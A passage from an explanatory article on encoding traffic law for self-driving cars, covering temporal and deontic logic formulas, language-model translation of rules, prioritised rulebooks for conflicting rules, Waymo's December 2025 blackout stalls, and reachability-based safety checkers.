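No vehicle broke the other three rules, on stopping, reversing and making room for emergency vehicles, because the situations they cover never arose. Nearly two-thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule, even though each recording lasted only a few seconds. The distance rule wasn't especially strict. With the group's settings, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need only about 11 m between them, compared with 103 m under the RSS example, though a car closing in on a slower one needs more. The near-perfect score for not impeding traffic is less impressive, because a driver fails only by going 34 mph too slow.

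Esterle and colleagues wrote formulas for six traffic rules and tested them on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in the German recordings and 4% in the Chinese ones. These figures are compatible with the 37% of vehicles that failed the Munich test, because even a momentary violation was enough to fail that test.

Violation rates also depend on how many drivers a rule applied to. An "if … then" formula counts as true whenever the "if" part is false, so a driver who never meets a stop sign counts as complying with the stop-sign rule. In the junction paper, about 90% of recorded vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, but most of them had no stop sign to obey. If a fifth of all the vehicles had faced one, the roughly 10% that broke the rule would be half of those it applied to. The usual violations were rolling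 through slowly and stopping on or just past the line.

Esterle and colleagues avoid this problem by also calculating how often a rule was broken when it applied. Unsafe lane changes were a tiny share of total driving time, but about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

The junction paper also reports that 18% of simulated vehicles broke the traffic-light rule. These vehicles behaved randomly, so the figure is not evidence of how often human drivers break it.

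### Proofs about overtaking

A program called a proof assistant can also check the reasoning behind a formula by verifying every step of a mathematical proof. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalise some of the highway rules in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes. They argue that a car which provably always obeys the rules can't be held responsible for a collision. This holds only if a court accepts the formulas as a correct reading of the law.

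In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues later formalised three German overtaking rules. The driver must not endanger anyone behind when pulling out, must return to the right-hand lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. They separate "codification", writing the logical form of a rule, from "concretisation", defining its terms, which they consider harder. Relying on court decisions, they interpret "endangered" as being left less than a safe distance, so the overtaking driver is allowed to make a following driver slow down if there is room to do it safely.

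They proved that their program for checking safe distance is correct in every case their braking model covers, and then generated the code with the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof assumes exact numbers, but the test used the computer's rounded ones. This probably makes little practical difference.

The rule about returning to the right lane caused more trouble. The researchers first wrote it as "always (the car starts to return ↔ it is safe to return)", where the double arrow means that each part must be true exactly when the other is. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the car's planner failed this rule because it didn't move back at the first safe moment. It passed once they weakened the rule to "the car starts to return → it is safe to return". But a car that stays in the left lane forever also passes the weaker version, so the rule no longer requires the car to return. Esterle and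 colleagues relaxed the same rule in the same way. It would be better to give the car a few seconds to start moving back once it is safe, which metric or signal temporal logic can express.

### The difference between "always" and "ought"

Temporal logic works well for checking a recording, because the car either kept to the limit or didn't. It works less well for reasoning about duties, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) explains. Whatever is always true is true now, but a car that ought to change lanes may fail to do so. If we write the duty as "always" and the car then breaks it, we have a contradiction. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the logic can't tell us what the car should do next.

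Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, keeps these ideas apart. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish four statements about a lane change:

- The car will change lanes, perhaps only because it skids.
- The car can change lanes, whether or not it does.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes, so the change results from its own action.
- The car ought to change lanes, which it may fail to do.

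Their logic represents the future as a branching tree in which every branch has a value. Each action rules out some branches. One action is better than another if it leads to better results whatever other road users do, and the car ought to bring about whatever all of its best available actions guarantee. The researchers also worked out how duties carry over. If a car ought to pull over now or at the next exit and doesn't pull over now, it ought to pull over at the next exit.

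When they wrote part of RSS in this logic, they found that its rules allow a car to help cause an accident between others, a problem that is hard to spot by reading the rules one at a time. They also built a program that checks whether a car's controller has a given obligation, and tried it on a published design for highway driving. The weakness of the approach is that the car's duties depend on values that someone has to assign to the branches.

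### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand requires someone who knows both law and logic, so researchers have tried having language models write them. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke tested several models on a set of 50 traffic rules, giving each model two worked examples. GPT-4 translated 73% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and 44% when they didn't.

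All of GPT-4's formulas in the step-by-step test were grammatical, so a syntax checker would have caught none of the mistakes. The most common mistake was a wrong connective, such as "and" in place of "or". One rule requires drivers to give way to pedestrians and cyclists "at roundabouts and crossroads". If a model translates that "and" literally, the formula applies only to a car that is at a roundabout and a crossroads at the same time. Since no car ever is, every car passes the check, including one that fails to give way.

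Experts can also make mistakes when writing these formulas. In one of the researchers' own examples, a driver must signal for a set number of seconds before overtaking, but as they define the operator, a single flash of the indicator during that time would satisfy the formula.

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. German courts had derived the rules from the solid white line. The method makes the model identify who must do what, then describe the traffic scene, and only then write the code. The scene matters because laws leave out so much. For example, the rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake where there is a solid line doesn't forbid overtaking a bicycle without leaving the lane. The method got 15 rules right, compared with 12 for direct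 translation and 11 for translation from a simplified form of English. With only 20 rules, the three-rule difference from direct translation could easily be luck.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that first matches Chinese traffic laws to types of driving situation, using a set of 5,897 scenarios. This improved the accuracy of the resulting requirements by 36.9% for what a driver must do and 38.2% for what a driver must not do. The researchers also built an onboard monitor that checks compliance in real time, and tested it in the field.

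Even with better models, the formulas still need checking. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that people without training in formal methods find it hard to tell whether a valid formula has the intended meaning. The study therefore has models explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and it discusses software that draws the formula as a timeline. Formulas can also be tested against recordings of real traffic. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a formula is probably wrong if nearly every driver breaks it. A formula that no driver ever breaks is also suspicious, because its condition may never be true.

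### Constraints learned from drivers

Another approach skips the law and infers constraints from what people do. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, train a model on recorded traffic to estimate how likely a driver is to go from one state *s* to the next, *s′*:

probability of *s′* given *s* ∝ exp(−φ(*s*, *s′*))

The function φ is low for movements that people often make and high for rare ones, and the planner uses φ ≤ 0.05 as a constraint. This approach is useful because much of good driving, such as how smoothly to brake, isn't written down anywhere.

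Like any network that imitates human drivers, the model may learn common violations as if they were permitted, because nothing in the equation separates legal from illegal movements. In the Munich motorway recordings, 22% of vehicles exceeded the limit, which is too many for a model to treat as a rare error. Geng and colleagues trained their model on inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions. Maierhofer and colleagues found the rolling stops in the same dataset, though not necessarily at the same junctions.

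*DRIVE* reports as its main result that its planner broke the learned constraint in 0.0% of cases on new motorway and roundabout recordings. This doesn't answer the objection, because it shows only that the planner stays within what the model has learned. A planner that copied every rolling stop could get the same score. A real test would check the planned trajectories against formulas like the Munich group's, and Geng and colleagues don't report one.

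The system's design suggests the objection is right, at least for speed. Geng and colleagues set the maximum speed by hand, at 13.9 m/s (31 mph), along with limits on acceleration and following distance. They leave obstacles and driving style to the learned part. The planned movements still broke either the speed cap or the equations of motion, which the researchers count together, in about 3–6% of cases.

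The objection is weaker where there is no written rule to break, or where most people break one for a good reason, such as crossing a solid line to get past a broken-down van. So it makes sense to write formulas for what the law requires and learn the rest from drivers. The written rules must override the learned ones, or the vehicle will follow common habits even where they break the law.

### What a formula can't settle

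Some disputes are about what the law means. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. But where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make this an exception to the right of way, so the two rules contradict each other. Courts often split the blame when such a merge ends in a collision. An engineer can write a formula in which either rule wins, but computation can't show which one a judge would prefer.

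Traffic laws also differ between places, often in more than their numerical limits. In Germany, a driver may turn right at a red light only where a green-arrow sign allows it, and the Munich group's traffic-light formula includes that exception. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right on red unless a sign forbids it, so the formula would need the opposite default.

One experimental system in the survey by Manas and colleagues looks up the local law during the drive. A language model then interprets the law, concluding, for example, that the car must stop for a school bus with flashing lights. This makes it easier for the car to cross a border, but no lawyer can check the interpretation before the car acts on it.

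A formula can give the wrong result if its inputs are wrong. *TR2MTL* assumes that the sensors identify every object correctly, and the junction rules assume a clear view and leave out pedestrians and cyclists. According to the survey, small changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and then the stop-sign rule never applies. The robustness score does not protect against such errors. If the car's map has a limit of 45 mph on a street where the posted limit is 30, a car doing 40 scores +5 when its true score is −10.

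## Rules that conflict, and situations with no permitted action

Traffic rules can conflict even if every formula is correct and every sensor works. Software that treats all the rules as hard constraints may then find no trajectory that satisfies them.

### A van, a solid line and a cyclist

Suppose a van has broken down with two wheels on the pavement, on a two-way street with a solid line down the middle. A cyclist has stopped beside it to help the driver. There are 3.5 m between the van and the line, and the cyclist takes up the first metre. A robotaxi 2 m wide comes up behind them, with three hard constraints in its software:

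- Leave cyclists at least 1.5 m of space.
- Don't cross a solid line.
- Don't block the road.

The robotaxi can wait behind the van and block the road, cross the line by 1 m to leave the cyclist 1.5 m of space, or stay in its lane and leave the cyclist only 0.5 m. Each of these options breaks one rule. Crossing the line by less than 1 m breaks two, because the robotaxi is still over the line and the cyclist has too little space. No action is permitted, so P(s) is empty.

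If engineers deleted the rule against blocking the road, the robotaxi would be allowed to wait. But it and everyone behind it would then wait until someone moved the van or the cyclist left. If the van had come into view too late for the robotaxi to stop, waiting wouldn't be possible.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that always leaves the car with a choice. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, on the principle that a car facing only bad outcomes must pick the least bad one.

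A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule r gives every outcome x a violation score r(x), as a soft constraint does. An outcome includes the car's movements and what other road users do. Each rule can have its own scale. For speeding, the score might be the time spent over the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For hitting people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when the car can't avoid a collision.

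One rule may have priority over another, the two may rank equally, or they may be incomparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x scores better.

These are the scores for the blocked street, assuming the van would be there for another ten minutes:

| Rule | Wait | Cross the line | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
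| Cyclist's space (metres short of 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocking the road (minutes) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Solid line (metres over it) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the rules rank in the table's order, the robotaxi should cross the line, because doing so breaks only the least important rule. If we swap the bottom two rules, it should wait, although none of the scores have changed. It should squeeze past the cyclist only if the rule about the cyclist's space ranks last.

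We could also rank the cyclist's space above both blocking the road and crossing the line, and leave those two incomparable. Waiting and crossing are then both better than squeezing past, but neither is better than the other, so the manufacturer can choose. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest open.

They also swapped the priority of two rules, clearance and lane keeping, in planning software for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, which had to get past a stationary vehicle. When clearance had priority, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When lane keeping had priority, the path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle.

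### Strict priority and weighted penalties

Under strict priority, the software compares two trajectories on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. The alternative is to give each rule a weight and add everything up:

total cost = w₁ × r₁(x) + w₂ × r₂(x) + …

Suppose oncoming traffic keeps the robotaxi from crossing the line for 30 seconds, so it has to wait or squeeze past the cyclist. The software assigns a penalty of 100 for each metre of space the cyclist loses and 1 for each second that each vehicle is delayed. Squeezing past takes one metre from the cyclist, a penalty of 100. If the robotaxi is alone, the penalty for waiting is 30, so it waits. With three cars behind it, the penalty for waiting is 4 × 30 = 120, so it squeezes past. No vehicle would have been delayed by more than 30 seconds,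 but the penalties for the four delays add up to more than the penalty for endangering the cyclist.

If the cyclist's weight were raised to 10,000, it would take more than 330 delayed vehicles to change the decision. That is enough for this street, but the engineer has to choose weights that also work in situations nobody has thought of. Under strict priority, no queue is long enough to justify squeezing past the cyclist.

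However, strict priority ignores how large a violation is. If the rule against crossing a solid line ranks above the rule against blocking the road, the robotaxi will hold up traffic for an hour rather than put a tyre 1 cm over the line. If the top rule is to minimise the risk of injury, the tiniest difference in risk decides every choice, and the car may never set off. People accept some risk to save time, and the earlier comparison of minutes with deaths also traded one against the other, using a weighted sum.

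A rulebook can combine the two methods by merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. It seems reasonable to weight comfort against travel time and rank the cyclist's safety above both.

### Relaxing the least important rules first

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that ranks its rules in a strict order. Optimal control means finding the steering and acceleration that minimise some quantity, in this case jerky driving, while meeting a set of constraints. The controller first searches for a solution that satisfies every rule. If it can't find one, it turns the lowest-ranking rules into soft constraints and searches again, moving up the order until it finds a solution.

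Suppose there are three priority groups, numbered from the least important. The software first tries relaxing nothing, then group 1, then group 2, then groups 1 and 2 together, and only then tries relaxing group 3. There are at most 2³ = 8 combinations to try, but a dozen groups would have 4,096. For each combination, the software solves a small optimisation problem at each time step, and each problem usually takes less than 0.01 seconds. The method is therefore fast when relaxing one or two groups is enough, but could be slow in the hardest situations.

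One of the simulated tests closely resembles the blocked street. A person was getting out of a parked vehicle, with another pedestrian and a moving vehicle nearby, and no trajectory satisfied all eight rules. The software relaxed the minimum-speed rule, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. Stopping was correct under the priority order, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might not be desirable. When they also relaxed the lane-keeping rule, the car went round the parked vehicle.

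In effect, they overrode their own ranking, which put staying in the lane above continuing to move. People may not know which ranking they want until they see how a car behaves under it.

Xiao and colleagues also use the method to grade trajectories, and a trajectory fails if the software can find a better one. In the same scene, they drew a trajectory by hand that came slightly too close to the moving vehicle, with a violation score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software found one that kept its distance but scored 0.742 for driving too slowly. The hand-drawn trajectory failed because clearance ranks above speed, even though many passengers and following drivers would probably have preferred it. The researchers accept that the test may fail too many trajectories and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

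### Ranking uncertain outcomes

The rulebook in its original form compares outcomes that have already happened, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the 2019 paper, therefore gives each rule a way of measuring risk and a threshold:

risk-aware score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

The risk can be defined as the average violation, the worst possible one, or the level that violations stay below with a chosen probability. Any risk below a threshold counts as zero, so that a tiny difference on the top rule doesn't determine every decision.

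In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) with pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does, a further 0.9% chance that someone takes any slowing down as an invitation to cross, and a 1% chance that someone does so only if the car brakes hard. The collision rule's score is the square of the impact speed.

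| Action | Chance of a collision | Score if it happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | 0 |
| Move 1 m out of the lane | 0 | – | 0 |

Compared with continuing, slowing down gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so it is better in the worst case and much worse on average. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, continuing is the best choice because it breaks no other rule. If not, the car should stop or move over, depending on whether the threshold for leaving the lane is at least 1 m. The priority order is the same in all these cases, so the choice of risk measure and threshold can matter as much as the order.

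The probabilities are made up for illustration, and a 0.1% chance of hitting someone would be far too high for something a robotaxi does many times a day. The example also has no oncoming traffic, so moving over looks free of collision risk. In the Romanian incident that inspired the example, someone had fallen in front of a Tesla, and the car steered round them into the other lane and hit an oncoming car.

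Wongpiromsarn uses the example of a 65 mph highway with 80 mph traffic as motivation but doesn't calculate scores for it. Suppose crash risk ranks above the speed limit. If the risk is below the threshold at both speeds, the car should obey the limit and drive at 65. It should drive at 80 only if 65 is riskier and the risk at 65 is above the threshold. To apply this, we would still need the missing figures on how often slow cars cause crashes on fast freeways.

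### Applying a rulebook ten times a second

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can weigh conflicting rules quickly enough to drive. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. Their controller uses model predictive control, which means it plans the next 3 seconds, carries out the first tenth of a second and then plans again.

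The controller sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers. It squares each violation and multiplies the result by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic law, 100 for comfort or 1 for efficiency. Only the physical limits on steering, acceleration and speed are hard constraints. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that these weights favour the higher tiers but don't give them strict priority.

Because the controller squares the violations, the top tier has less protection than the weights suggest. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s adds a penalty of 100,000, the same as going about 3 cm past the margin at the edge of the road. This trade-off seems harmless, but a large enough reduction in lower-tier penalties can still outweigh the penalty for a safety violation.

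On a workstation, the controller took a median of 28 milliseconds to make a plan, well within the 100 available. The slowest plan took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s would travel 86 m. The researchers then set the software to stop after 90 milliseconds and use the best plan it had found. This cut the maximum to 104 milliseconds, and about 12% of plans reached the 90-millisecond limit. A car's onboard computer might be slower, and the controller is most likely to run out of time in the hardest situations.

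The researchers tested the controller in 150 simulated scenes based on traffic that Waymo recorded. It relaxed the collision constraint in 2.5% of time steps, the road-edge constraint in 4.9%, the speed limit in 1.6% and the planned route in about 17%. Relaxing the collision constraint means entering a 3 m buffer around another road user, which usually isn't a crash.

Hajieghrary and colleagues take these rates as a sign that the tiers work. But the controller relaxed the road-edge rule, which is in the safety tier, three times as often as the speed limit, which is in the tier below. The two rules may rarely have conflicted, so the rates can't show whether the priorities worked.

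In a better test, the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight. With the tiers, average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points lower than the recorded human drivers' average. Without them, the gap grew to 0.91 points, and raising every weight to 100 million widened it slightly. The ordering therefore seems to help more than high penalties do.

The controller has some weaknesses that the average does not show. It complied with the speed limit 97.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the human drivers, and it has no rule for stop signs or for yielding at crosswalks.

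### Stopping to ask a human

The robotaxi behind the van can also stop and contact a remote worker. The worker may see through the car's cameras that the other lane is empty and tell the car to cross the line. This works even in situations that no engineer wrote a rule for. But the car blocks the road until the worker answers, so how well this works depends on the response time.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic signal that has lost power as a four-way stop, but may request confirmation before crossing, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion, and Waymo paused its service.

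Even a few requests per car can cause a backlog. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). If all 70 were helping 800 cars in one city and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, if each car asked once an hour, they would receive about 13 a minute.

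In a power cut, each car might reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and request a check from the operators each time. The operators can now answer each car only once every 5.7 minutes on average, so each car drives for two minutes and then stands still for nearly four, often at a junction. The real cars requested checks less often than this, but a check that delays one car by a few seconds can still block a city when hundreds of cars request one together.

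Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand, or about 4% of the stoppages, so most of the cars presumably started moving again without that help.

Waymo cars slowed traffic, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that they also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

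Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told a state regulator's conference in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Even if that is accurate, one blocked ambulance can matter more than hundreds of late commuters. A single score for minutes of blocked road would not capture this difference, so a rulebook would need a separate, higher-ranking rule for emergency vehicles.

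Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. This is hard if the remote operators handle every car separately. Rulebooks have a similar weakness when each car uses one to judge only its own trajectory, because waiting may be the best choice for every car even when it is bad for the fleet.

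Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller. Wang reports that the company's product director told the hearing Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. In rulebook terms, keeping the road clear now ranks above asking for confirmation during a power cut, where it used to rank below.

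This is probably the right change, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. But Waymo doesn't report how often its operators disagreed with the cars, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes the checks were preventing.

### Who should set the priority order

Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, sorted into a dozen priority groups. Their own cars used about 15 rules. They consider it settled that human safety comes first and leave the order of the other groups open to debate. If safety is one group, the other eleven can be ranked in about 40 million ways.

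They argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by national or global regulations after a public debate, not by engineers. One of their experiments is a good argument for this. Two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of the car, one of them in the car's lane, and a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the planned path swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this left more distance for braking and made the impact slower. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that were someone else's, the car stayed in its lane and the impact was faster.

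A manufacturer has a financial reason to rank the rules in the order that avoids blame, even if more people get hurt. There is some justification for staying in the lane, since the driver on the correct side of the road has done nothing wrong. But this is a choice about who should bear the risk, and the company paying the damages shouldn't make it alone.

Regulators can't rank 200 rules for every situation either, and Wongpiromsarn cites survey evidence that people disagree about the best way to drive. It would be more realistic for regulators to rank the few rules that protect people and for manufacturers to arrange the rest. Regulators would also need to set the acceptable level of risk. In the pedestrian example, a manufacturer could follow the official ranking exactly and still choose a risk threshold that lets the car keep going. The Torc controller logs how far it relaxes each rule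 in every planning cycle, and similar records would let an investigator check which rules a car had relaxed and which it had relaxed them to satisfy.

Priorities may also need to change within minutes in an emergency. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their notices about areas to avoid, but at the hearing the company's representative wouldn't commit to doing so, according to KQED. The state holds most of the power to regulate Waymo, so the city officials who know which streets an ambulance needs have no direct way to make the cars avoid those streets.

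## Checking each planned movement before the car carries it out

A planner may not follow its priority order, even if the order is a good one. An optimiser can run out of time, and a neural network may have learned to behave differently. Many designs therefore put a second program, the checker, between the planner and the controls. The planner proposes a trajectory several times a second, the checker tests each one, and the car carries out only those that pass.

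Checking a trajectory for collisions is much harder than checking it against a speed limit, because the result depends on where other people will be in a few seconds.

### Reachable sets

Planners usually work with the most likely forecast of what others will do, but a checker that has to guarantee safety must also cover unlikely movements. For each road user, it computes a reachable set, which is all the states that person or vehicle could reach within a given time, under stated assumptions. The checker rejects the planned trajectory if the car would be in a place where someone else could be at the same moment. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried this method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

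Reachable sets grow quickly. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph), can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and won't exceed 13.9 m/s (31 mph). After one second it will be between 7.5 and 12.4 m further on. After three seconds it could be anywhere from 10 to 40 m further on, and it may also have changed lanes. In busy traffic, almost any plan that covers several seconds will cross an area that another vehicle could occupy, so a checker that required a clear path for the whole plan would hardly let the car move.

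In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff leave illegal movements out of the reachable sets, which describe where other road users could go. The software therefore assumes that a car behind will keep its distance and not drive into the back of the automated one. It can stop assuming legal behaviour from any road user who breaks a rule. Pek and Althoff also check only the beginning of the plan, together with a fallback manoeuvre.

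### The fail-safe trajectory

The way out is a fail-safe trajectory, a fallback manoeuvre that usually ends in a stop. In each planning cycle, the software goes through these steps:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The checker computes the reachable sets of everyone nearby.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which an escape certainly exists.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every reachable set.
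5. If this works, the car starts on the proposed trajectory, with the fail-safe trajectory attached to the end of the checked part.
6. If it doesn't work, the car stays on the last trajectory that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

The car rarely reaches the fail-safe part, because a new plan normally passes the check first. A driver does something similar when pulling out to overtake while keeping a gap to drop back into.

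The fail-safe trajectory has to end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as following the car in front at a safe distance or standing still in a suitable place, which excludes the middle of a junction.

Starting the escape as late as possible keeps the checker from interfering too early. With the values from Pek and Althoff's test drives, a car doing 31 mph towards a stationary obstacle has to start braking about 28 m away, but if the next lane is free, it can wait until about 17 m and swerve instead. The checker therefore lets the planner continue for longer when the next lane is free.

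### Why a car that starts safe stays safe

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the first step is safe and that each safe step leads to another. The car starts at a standstill. It follows the first plan if that plan passes the check, and otherwise stays where it is.

Suppose the car is already following a trajectory that passed the check. If the next plan also passes, the car switches to it and has a new fail-safe ending. If the next plan fails, the car keeps its old trajectory. The old fail-safe ending still works because the earlier check covered everything other road users could do from then on, including whatever they have done since. Either way, the car is following a trajectory that passed, so the same reasoning applies to the next cycle.

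Nothing in this argument depends on how the planner works. It could be a neural network, or it could pick trajectories at random.

The argument depends on the assumptions behind the reachable sets. The sensors must detect everyone who comes into view, and the car must follow its trajectory closely enough to stay within a margin for error. Other people must obey the law, except where the software has allowed for them to break it. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee also relies on assumptions about how others behave. Like RSS, it ensures only that the car won't cause a crash.

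### Why the checker is easier to trust

A planner has to find a good trajectory among many possible ones, and nobody can fully write down what makes a trajectory good. A checker only has to confirm that a given trajectory stays out of certain areas and satisfies certain formulas. Engineers can write those conditions down and prove properties of them, as they did for the safe-distance program described earlier. They can then retrain the planner every week without redoing the proof.

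Checking on the road also avoids having to test everything in advance, because the checker needs to deal only with the situation the car is in. Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that no two traffic situations are the same, and that verifying them all beforehand would be impractical. The same program can also be useful before the car goes on the road. *Trajectory Supervisor Module Documentation* describes a checker that can rate stored trajectories as well as live ones, which helps developers find the dangerous moments in a recording.

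The Munich checker is only relatively simple, because it needs a detailed map, a program that predicts legal movements and an optimiser that plans the escape manoeuvre. If any of these fails, the car falls back on its previous trajectory and may brake unnecessarily.

### Test drives and recorded traffic

The main experiments are in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich that the carmaker BMW helped to fund. Over two days in 2018, Pek made 127 test drives in a BMW on a closed site. Some used a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one drive, this planner accelerated the BMW to about 22 mph towards a foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW just in front of it. In another drive, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked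 hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

The car remained safe in every drive. This is strong evidence that a real car can follow the escape manoeuvres, but weaker evidence about safety in traffic, because all the other moving road users were simulated. Each check took 13–26 milliseconds in the three drives for which Pek and Althoff report computing times.

Pek tested the checker in more complicated traffic using three recordings from the Munich area: a left turn across oncoming cars and a cycle lane, a lane change in dense traffic, and a pedestrian who steps into the road while looking at a phone. For the left turn and the pedestrian, Pek tried the checker with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users.

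The checker kept even this planner from causing a collision. At the junction, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and stood still for less than 2 seconds before turning. In the pedestrian scenario, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with the reckless planner and 6.09 m/s with a careful one. An unchecked journey time would not be a useful comparison, because a planner that ignores a pedestrian gets past sooner only if the car hits the pedestrian or happens to miss.

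The pedestrian result depends on Pek having removed a legal assumption for this person before the check ran, namely that someone on the pavement will not step out in front of a car. With that assumption in place, the reachable set would have left out what the pedestrian then did. Pek suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to remove the assumption. The guarantee would then depend on how well that program predicts who is about to break the law.

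### How often the checker gets in the way

To measure unneeded interventions, Pek recorded a human driving a 17 km route in commuter traffic and ran the checks afterwards. The planned trajectory in each check was the path the car would follow if the driver's current steering and acceleration stayed constant for 6 seconds. The drive with the most failures took 21 minutes, and 6,056 of its 6,157 checks passed.

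| Why the other 101 checks failed | Number |
|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 |
| Uncertain sensor data | 18 |
| Pedestrian in the road | 3 |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 |
| Optimiser found no solution | 14 |
| A car left the mapped area to park | 7 |

Pek counts the first three causes as justified, which leaves 54 of the failures as false alarms. Braking because of uncertain data is arguably often unneeded too, and including those cases would bring the number of false alarms to as many as 72.

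The software checked about five times a second, so a failure rate of 1.64% works out at an average of one failure every 12 seconds. Many of the failures came in clusters, and the seven from the parked car were a single event. In the longest false alarm, the car would have slowed from 30 to 20 mph in 1.75 seconds. Pek and Althoff think passengers wouldn't immediately notice this. That seems optimistic, and a driver following closely would certainly notice.

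Limited computing time is another source of false alarms, because the amount of computation changes with the number of road users around the car. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore starts with a rough, cautious check and refines it while there is time. The rough check is quick because it overestimates the area that other road users could occupy, so on a crowded street it may reject a plan that a finer check would accept.

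The missing right-of-way rules cause false alarms that are hard to remove without weakening the safety guarantee. Without these rules, the prediction allows for an oncoming car turning across the automated car's path, so the automated car brakes. Adding the rules removes these false alarms, but the proof then covers only oncoming drivers who give way. Every assumption about other people that makes the car less cautious also excludes some real accidents from the guarantee.

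Pek also asked 31 people to try adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without the checker. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. But the version with the checker also received information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary version ignored, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than the checker.

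### Checking a language model's decisions

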